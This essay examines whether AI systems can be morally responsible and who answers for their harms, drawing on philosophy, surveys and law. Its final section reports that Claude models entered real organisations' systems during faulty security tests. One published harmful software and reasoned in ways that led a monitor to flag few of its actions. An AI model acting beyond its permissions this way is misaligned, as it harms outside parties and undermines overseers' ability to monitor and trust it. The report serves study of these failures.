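In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because its makers and operators could not have predicted or prevented what it did, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap and usually explain it by the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility.

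Vallor and Vierkant call these two conditions a red herring. People often fail to meet them too, and if that cancelled responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for much. Like McGeer and Vargas, they justify blame by its tendency to make people more responsible over time.

They think the real difference between people and AI systems is that people are vulnerable to one another. Someone who harms another person may face anger, shame and exclusion, and has reason to change partly because these hurt. Software feels none of this. The people behind it can, but they often work so far from those it affects that complaints never reach them.

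Their main example begins with the doctor who cannot say why she missed a diagnosis. In a second version, the patient uploads his test results and an automated system makes the same mistake. A medical professional occasionally checks samples of the system's results but never meets patients. In the first version, both the doctor and the patient know who has to answer for the mistake, even if she turns out to be blameless. His distress may make her more careful. In the second version, the professional belongs to a team of engineers and data scientists. The patient never placed his trust in any of them, and none of them has an obvious duty to face him.

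Vallor and Vierkant then suppose that the professional invented the system, built it and is its only user. She may have no more idea than the team did why it went wrong, but she is clearly the one who must answer to the patient. They conclude that the gap in the second version comes from dividing the work among many people, not from a lack of knowledge or control.

This is good evidence that understanding the error is not what matters. It is weaker evidence that vulnerability is, because the inventor also decided, alone, to build the system and use it on this patient, which the team did not. Someone could hold her responsible for those decisions whether or not she can feel shame. A manager who feels no shame and retires tomorrow has little to fear from the applicant's anger, but nobody would excuse her for that reason. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that she is still the kind of being that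 blame can usually affect. Their case against machines would then depend on machines having no feelings, which they treat as obvious and do not argue for.

Automation can also leave people vulnerable when their vulnerability serves no purpose. An airline's desk agent could once call the operations staff for a stranded passenger, but now she may only be able to direct the passenger to an app. The passenger's anger can still hurt her, but she cannot learn anything from it, because she did not cause the problem and cannot fix it.

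### Good behaviour as the test

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argued that the usual standard for holding machines responsible is higher than the one people apply to each other. She imagined a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if she had never found out, but her resentment makes breaking promises unpleasant for him. Gogoshin thought blame mostly works this way, as a kind of training. People can rarely see one another's motives, so they also approve of someone who helps a stranger only to impress bystanders.

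She reasoned that if blame and praise respond to behaviour and shape it, they require only the ability to behave reliably according to moral norms. A robot with that ability would be morally responsible, even if it had no feelings and did not act for moral reasons. She accepted that people might want more from one another, including acting well for the right reasons, but thought blame and praise could not secure it.

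Gogoshin's standard has odd results in cases of wrongdoing, because it holds a machine responsible mainly when the machine behaves well. She held that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the ability that makes people responsible. A habitual swindler would then be less responsible than a well-behaved machine, although he is the one people most want to blame. Similarly, if the hiring model marks down everyone from certain towns, it does not reliably conform to norms of fairness, so it is not responsible for treating the man unfairly.

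She also considered the objection that a robot cannot feel guilt or be forgiven, so blaming it would create a "blame vacuum" and might make it a scapegoat for people. One of her replies drew on Angela Smith's distinction between being responsible for something and being someone others should actively blame. A machine might be responsible even if reproaching it were always pointless. This view is consistent but of little use to the applicant, who cannot get a meaningful apology from the machine and would still have to ask people to change the model.

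Vallor and Vierkant replied that blame is supposed to develop people who understand moral reasons, and that good behaviour alone is not enough. When engineers improve a machine's behaviour, the moral understanding belongs to the engineers. They used the philosopher Per-Erik Milam's example of an asteroid, which does not become responsible when someone steers it away from the Earth.

### Answers from machines

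Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, made the more modest proposal that machines could be answerable in a limited sense. He agreed that they are not moral agents, but he thought people lose touch with the world around them when devices do things for no apparent reason. He proposed that designers could build some devices to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it.

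In one of Tigard's examples, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why her lights are dimming, and it tells her that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. In another, a music app plays a band that the listener has never heard of. Asked why, the app might say that he liked similar music before, or that a record label paid to reach listeners like him. These answers don't describe the computations involved. Tigard also counted acknowledging a mistake, or behaving differently next time, as a kind of answer.

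A language model could easily give such answers, but it might mention the listener's taste and leave out the record label's payment. Tigard recognised that answerable devices could deceive people and did not claim that designers should always build them. Vallor and Vierkant thought he had reduced answering to an exchange of information. A device that truthfully explains why it dimmed the lights has given the woman what she wanted. But if she had been on the stairs at the time and had broken a hip, she might want someone to care that she was hurt.

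Sparrow and Flenady doubted that machines can give answers in the ordinary sense. They drew on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an act in which the speaker takes responsibility for defending it with reasons. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to rescue a favourite toy. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady argued that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot be responsible for what they say either. A machine's output would then be no one's testimony, and would justify a belief only if some person accepted responsibility for it.

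Sparrow and Flenady argued that machines cannot be responsible because a being can be responsible only if it makes sense to think it could feel remorse. People tell remorse from mere irritation by the face and voice, they argued, so nobody would know what it meant to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. This explanation ties responsibility closely to having an expressive body, and they admitted that many philosophers would reject it. The rest of their argument needs only the premise that machines are not responsible, whatever the reason.

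The claim about justification seems too strong. A smoke alarm asserts nothing, but people are right to leave the building when it sounds, because alarms have a good record. Similarly, if a model's recommendations have usually turned out well, that is a reason to take the next one seriously. But an applicant who is given a model's explanation of his rejection usually has no record of how often such explanations are true, so he has good reason to want a named person at the company to check the explanation and take responsibility for it.

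### Whether a model's outputs express its judgements

On Smith's account, the manager is responsible for her low opinion of the man if it reflects a judgement that others can ask her to defend. By the same test, the model would be responsible for marking him down only if it had judgements of its own.

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) argued that AI systems have beliefs in a broad sense. They treated a belief as a state that disposes a system to reason and act as if something were true, whatever the system is made of. A program that rates an applicant a bad credit risk and then refuses her a card meets this description. They also accepted the term "belief-like" for such states.

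They discussed two people whom the COMPAS program had scored for risk of reoffending. Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, got 8. Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted another, got 3. One of them thought the score wronged Borden even if nobody ever saw it or acted on it, and the other did not. Both suspected that whether a program could be responsible for such a wrong would depend on what kind of agent it was.

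*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models have no judgements in the sense that responsibility requires. In Keshet's view, responsible beings make commitments, which means that their thoughts have meaning for them and that they can recognise their acts as their own. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's words. The software picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, which Keshet does not count as choosing. Models that reason at length generate more text by the same method.

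Keshet is right that randomness does not amount to choice, but the rest of his argument does not follow from how the software picks tokens. A complete description of someone's neurons would not mention commitments either. The question is whether anything inside the system plays the part that a judgement plays in a person, and some evidence suggests a partial resemblance. When researchers altered Claude's internal state so that it no longer represented a rabbit, the model often ended its line of verse differently. Keshet's description of training as learning to predict the next word in human text is also incomplete, because current models go through further training that rewards them for the results of their own outputs. None of this shows that a model takes its words as commitments, but describing the last step of the process is not enough to rule that out.

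His better evidence is that models are inconsistent. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either position as binding. People are inconsistent too. The manager believes in fair hiring but rejects a man for his accent, though she can notice the conflict afterwards and be troubled by it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that a model can argue for several incompatible moral views on request. It is therefore hard to say which, if any, is its own.

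The test that would help with the manager could also be used on the hiring model. The company could add evidence to the application that people from the man's town do the job as well as anyone else, and see whether the penalty disappears. If it does, the model was treating the town as a sign of ability, which is at least close to a judgement. If the penalty remains, the town's name may lower the score in the way a bad video link might. Even if the penalty disappeared, it would still be unclear whose judgement it was. The model could have picked it up from its training text or from the employer's standing instructions, and different instructions might reverse it within seconds.

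### Whether a model responds to moral reasons

Fischer and Ravizza held that people are responsible for a decision only if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern. According to Gogoshin's summary, the philosopher Christian List set similar conditions for AI systems. The system must be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on those judgements, get the information it needs, and control which option it takes. List saw no reason in principle why a machine could not meet these conditions, since companies can meet them through ethics committees and compliance departments.

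Keshet argued that models do not respond to reasons at all, because their behaviour follows statistical patterns and they do not recognise reasons as reasons. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), by contrast, counts a system as reasoning morally if it forms rules, checks them for consistency and applies them to new cases, whether or not it experiences doing so. It treats intentions similarly, as plans that organise what a system does next. But it leaves open whether full moral responsibility also requires consciousness.

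In their 2024 reply to Gogoshin, Vallor and Vierkant said that machines understand neither norms nor the reasons behind people's reactions. The claim about norms is now harder to defend. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well models and individual people could predict Americans' average judgements of everyday behaviour in various settings. The norms were mostly unwritten. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in average judgements, and the model did better than nearly every individual. GPT-5 reached 91%, although its average error was larger. Newer models have since replaced both.

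A system can predict norms without being guided by them. A con artist may know exactly what his victims consider decent, and that knowledge makes him more dangerous. The models also made systematic mistakes, and the paper does not conclude that they have a human kind of social intelligence. Still, a person who predicted other people's reactions this well would normally count as understanding the norms. If models lack something, it is more likely to be concern for what the norms protect. Vallor and Vierkant also claimed that models lack this concern, and success at prediction does not count against that claim.

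This changes which excuse would fit the model. A small child is exempt from responsibility partly because he does not know what others expect of him. A model cannot be exempt on that ground if it can explain why employers should ignore an applicant's home town and then marks a man down for his. Levy would ask whether the model was conscious of the fact that made its recommendation unfair, but researchers have no agreed way to find out whether a model is conscious of anything.

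The other half of Fischer and Ravizza's condition may be harder for models to meet. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people cannot assume that digital systems are moral agents, because others can upgrade them, attack them or instruct them to change their characteristics. Levy's neuroscientist, who could alter a man's character and later change it back, is a thought experiment, but an employer can do something similar to a model by editing a paragraph of instructions. If the employer told the model to prefer local applicants, the process that rejected the applicant looks more like the employer's than the model's.

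### Whether retraining holds a model to account

People hold each other responsible partly by demanding that they change. If the applicant complains and engineers retrain the model until it ignores home towns, he gets some of what he would want from the manager. Gogoshin compares blame to training, which makes the cases of the model and the manager look alike.

McGeer's account suggests how the manager and the model differ. In McGeer's version of a successful complaint, the manager could argue back, but she changes because she sees that she cannot justify the rejection. When engineers retrain a model, the engineers consider the complaint, not the model. The training then changes the model's numerical settings, and would do so just as readily if the complaint were unfounded or the company wanted the model to discriminate more.

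A model can also respond directly to the man's objection if it is in the model's input, and may withdraw its recommendation and write an apology. This looks more like the exchange McGeer describes, because his objection changes the response. But an ordinary model retains nothing from the conversation when it starts the next application, unless someone has stored it. It may also give in to a bad objection as politely as to a good one. The company could check by submitting both kinds and seeing whether only the good ones change the recommendation.

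It is also unclear what would be held to account. Thousands of copies of the model may be running when the man complains, and a retrained version may replace them all the next day. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that the abilities they think make someone a person must last over time, whereas a running copy of a language model may last only minutes. By contrast, the manager who apologises is the same woman who rejected the man, and she has to live with having done it. Retraining is therefore closer to repair or re-education than to accountability, although it may protect the next applicant better than the manager's guilt would.

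### Responsibility without feelings

Much of this disagreement is about whether a being without feelings could be responsible. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it could at least be a person. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that two abilities are enough to make someone a full member of society in matters of justice: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. They argue that neither requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Rawls designed his account so that people who disagree about the nature of the mind could all accept it, and requiring sentience would bring those disputes back in.

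They do not think that current systems have either ability, or that either will appear by itself as models improve, so developers would probably have to build such systems deliberately. They think this may soon be possible, and that artificial persons should then have different rights and responsibilities from human persons, because the two would differ in how long they last and why they cooperate.

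A machine with a real sense of justice would be a hard case for Vallor and Vierkant. If it were told that it had treated the man unfairly, it could see that this was true, put the matter right and treat later applicants better because doing so was fair, without needing shame to motivate it. The man might still feel that something was missing, because apologizing would not have pained the machine. People usually want a wrongdoer to mind what she did as well as correct it. Philosophers have not settled, even for human beings, whether minding is necessary for responsibility or only for some of the responses that go with it.

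*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and Cunningham, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can assign separately, for practical purposes. For example, a society could give some obligations to an AI system that makes contracts, so that there is an "individual" to sanction when it breaks a contract, without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

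This could be useful, but a sanction works only if its target has something to lose. Current systems own nothing, so they cannot compensate anyone. If the company puts money into an account for the model and a court takes it, the company bears the loss. This may be a convenient way to pay victims, but it does not make the model responsible in the sense the man means when he is angry with it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* discusses a similar distinction that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders drew in 2004. They thought a mindless machine could be accountable for its actions without being responsible for them.

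### Whom people blame

Many people blame machines. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with about 200 Americans each. Participants read about real defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were seeking release on bail. In one experiment, either a human adviser or an AI program had advised the judge. In the other, either a judge or a program had made the decision. Participants then rated eight kinds of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

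Participants gave people and programs similar ratings for causing the outcome, for blame and for having to compensate anyone harmed. Blame and compensation got the least support of the eight kinds of responsibility. Participants thought humans had more responsibility for the task itself, including the duty to see that it went well and the skill and authority to do it. They most supported the duty to justify the decision, which they expected as much of a program that decided about bail as of a judge, and only slightly less of a program that gave advice. The samples were younger and more liberal than the American public, and participants were responding to a short description, which is very different from being refused bail.

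In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warned that a system that explains its decisions afterwards may seem to act for reasons, and so to deserve blame. Its developers could then use it to deflect blame from themselves. An explanation might even shift blame to the person it is meant to help. If the company tells the man that two more years of experience would have got him the job, the result may seem to have been within his control, although he had no control over how the model treated his home town.

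A year later, the group tested part of this warning in three studies with 1,153 people in total, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). Simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for instance because it cited race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more but not the system, which is the opposite of what the warning predicted.

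This is reassuring about short written explanations. It is less informative about a language model that discusses its decision, apologises and answers follow-up questions, because that is much more like talking to someone who has their own reasons.

The best predictor of whether participants blamed the system was whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought it did blamed the system about as much as they blamed the people involved, and the rest did not blame it. The researchers tried and failed to change how independent the system seemed, so they based this conclusion largely on participants' written reasons. Those reasons may be incomplete, as anyone's account of why they blamed someone may be.

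## Who answers when no one can explain what an AI system did

If it makes no sense to blame the model for marking the man down because of his home town, he will want to know which people he can blame. The company may tell him that nobody chose this result. Its staff never asked the model to consider towns, the developer never mentioned them, and neither can explain why his town counted against him.

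### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the device will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought that machines that learn fit neither pattern. His argument runs roughly:

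1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines cannot predict or control what those machines will do in a particular case.
3. So they are not responsible for some of what these machines do.
4. The machines are not responsible either.
5. So sometimes nobody is responsible.

Matthias said little about the fourth step, which Kneer and Christen (2024) state as a separate premise in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. One of Matthias's examples was a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

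Opacity is one of Matthias's grounds for the second step. Engineers cannot read and correct a neural network line by line, as they can an ordinary program, so Matthias thought they could only feed it test cases and watch what it did. He also argued that a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, and that some machines work too fast for anyone to supervise.

The hiring model does not change its settings as it reads applications, so the argument here depends more on opacity than on learning. The company could not have foreseen this rejection, but it could have measured how the model treated applicants from different towns. Matthias did not think such statistics were enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. Yet people are often responsible for risks they know about only statistically. For example,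 a bus company has to inspect all its tyres even though it cannot predict which one will burst.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He thought holding a programmer or commander responsible for such a weapon's war crime would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that the argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether the weapon does harm. Commanders decide whether to send it, even if they don't choose its targets. Deborah Johnson had argued in 2015 that complex technology does not inevitably create a responsibility gap, because people decide what to build, whether to use it and who will be responsible for it.

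Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without warning buyers of the dangers. But he thought modern societies could not do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as medical diagnosis. This argument is more convincing for medicine than for hiring. A village without a pathologist might reasonably accept a program that sometimes reports cancer where there is none, if the alternative is no diagnosis. But the company could have had people read the applications, so it needs some evidence that the model would do the job at least as fairly.

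The reply also has a limit, because choosing to run a risk is different from choosing the harm. Suppose the company tested the model thoroughly and a fault remained that no reasonable test would have found. Its decision to use the model may have been a good one, and nobody may be to blame for the rejection. Many accidents are like this. Matthias himself described a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The applicant's position is worse because he bears the loss himself.

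### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argued that such cases have an abundance of responsible people, not a shortage. He meant that many people must answer for the harm, not that many are to blame. In his view, someone must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the obligation required. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers have to guard against hitting people, so he owes the child's parents an account, even if he can say only that he did his best. Giubilini (2025) explains in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that Kiener thinks someone who opens a door and breaks an unseen vase behind it owes no such account, because people have no general obligation to guard against vases behind doors.

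Kiener then described a crash involving a self-driving car. Carol designed the software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener held that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, as must any testers, regulators and designers who contributed to it. On this view, a person's responsibility does not shrink because more people share it, although a smaller contribution may make the obligation weaker.

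David Shoemaker would disagree even about the lorry driver, because the accident reflects no judgement that the driver made or needs to revise. Kiener's account also fills only part of the gap that Matthias described, since it does not identify anyone to blame. It would still give the applicant people who owe him an account of what happened, which he wants. In practice, though, if a dozen people owe him an answer, each can send him to the next.

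Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems. Either many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, or an organisation acted and may be responsible as a group. Both problems can arise without computers. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them did not, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. A manslaughter case against the company collapsed, largely because prosecutors could not prove any one senior person guilty. Parliament later made it possible to convict a company for gross failures in how its senior managers organised its activities.

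AI can make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when something goes wrong. In the applicant's case, one firm trained the model, another adapted it for recruitment, a committee set the pass mark at 70, and a recruiter accepted the recommendation. Understanding the model better would not settle which of them he should ask. The company could settle this by naming that person before it used the model, which would also address Vallor and Vierkant's worry that nobody in such a team has a clear duty to face the person harmed.

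### What a person can answer for

The person the company names can explain why it chose this model, what tests it ran and what limits it set, even if she cannot explain why the model penalised the town. She can also have someone read the man's application again. If nobody compared the scores of applicants from different towns, although this would have taken only an afternoon, she has no good answer, and the man has a reason to blame the company whatever happened inside the model.

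*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent manage her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to that pattern, and she could not have seen it in any single refusal.

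Baum and colleagues propose that she set out four things before the agent starts:

- what it is meant to achieve
- what it may and may not do
- what else matters in her role, such as looking after students and keeping unpublished work confidential
- when it must stop and ask her

She should then inspect what the agent has done and revise her instructions. If a student complains, what matters is whether her instructions and checks were good enough for someone in her position, not whether she foresaw that particular refusal. She owes the student an answer even if she cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed.

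If her instructions and checks were reasonable, she owes the student an account but does not deserve blame. She may deserve blame if she was careless. If she gave clear instructions and the agent did not follow them, the company that supplied it must also answer for that. Baum and colleagues think she and the supplier can both be fully answerable for the same harm. They leave open who should pay compensation and do not cover cases where several people's agents interact.

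The proposal depends on records that she can read and trust, but an agent's explanations of its own choices may be unfaithful. She can do some checks without those explanations, such as counting how many students the agent turned away. But a single serious mistake, such as sending a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, leaves no pattern to find, so for those she has to rely on limits set beforehand. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that instructions and inspections can become "oversight theatre", in which people fill in the forms and nothing changes. They conclude that if nobody can properly oversee an agent in a high-risk job, nobody should use it for that job yet.

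### How the law avoids the machine's reasons

Courts dealt with unexplained harm long before computers. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street, who could not show how it had happened. The court held that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse's owner had to show that his staff had not been careless.

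Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and harming someone as a result. A Canadian tribunal applied this idea to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares, and it wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after booking. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It did not need to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, because the airline was liable for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

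An employer is also usually liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. So if a recruiter carelessly approves whatever the model recommends, the injured person can often sue the company. The rule does not cover the model, since it is neither an employee nor a legal person. Courts can instead treat what the software does as the company's own conduct, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. They may also allow claims against the software's supplier. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley sue the software firm Workday for discrimination, on the theory that it had acted as the agent of employers that used its tools to screen applicants.

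Product liability goes further than negligence because the injured person has to prove a defect in the product but not carelessness by its maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

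Several of its provisions address the problems that Matthias raised. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either point once the person shows that it is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. Makers can generally still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

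The Directive would not help the rejected applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or lost earnings alone. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over other harms from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law, parts of which also do not require proof of motive.

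In the United States, state law mostly governs liability for defective products, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead. Congress is considering broader rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and neither it nor two rival proposals had become law.

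### When Claude entered outside systems

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents that such a rule might cover. Its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests in which they were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had given them access.

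Anthropic gave two accounts of why the models did this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, explained that the models had generally believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

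For evidence, Anthropic's researchers read the models' written reasoning, paused the records at various points to ask questions, examined the models' internal activity, and reran parts of each incident with the details changed.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. But when researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. In reruns of one point in the incident, stronger signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that possibility, raising the rate from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped the original plan only when researchers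 clearly told it that the target was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have had a different reason. When questioned, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had permission. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference to its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. So its assumption that the company was part of the exercise probably affected its actions, although it had hardly examined that assumption.

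A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped once it recognised a real company's name. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers reran the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

None of these methods is reliable alone. Written reasoning has known gaps, translations of internal activity contain errors, and the models' answers changed with the wording of the question. The reruns started partway through, often after a model had begun to misbehave, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. The reruns are still the best evidence, because they changed one detail and measured the result without relying on Claude's account of itself. They show that Mythos 5's stated belief explains its conduct poorly, but cannot show whether it knew it was on the real internet. Internal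 signals weakly suggested unspoken doubts. Anthropic did not find a single cause in the model's training.

Anthropic could answer for the incidents without first settling these questions. It described the faulty setup as a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, but wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It had tried to notify three affected organisations within four days of starting its review, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. It later notified a fourth and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

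According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused some tests, added a monitor that can block attempts to leave a test environment, and asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed and each task can be solved. It also asked them to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access. The request for solvable tasks matters because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up after losing its target, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it from ending the test.

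The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called this a supply-chain problem because the same partner had built all the tests. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on after seeing signs that the systems were real. Anthropic accepted responsibility for both the setup and its models' conduct, so the affected organisations are less likely to be left with nobody to ask. But accepting responsibility for repairs does not settle who owes compensation. An organisation that sued for negligence could focus on whether Anthropic and Irregular had checked the connection and watched the tests, without proving what Claude believed.

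The models' reasons mattered more for preventing another incident. If Claude had made an honest mistake, sealed environments and clearer instructions might have been enough. Biased reasoning also calls for changes to training, and it can mislead the systems that supervise a model. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.
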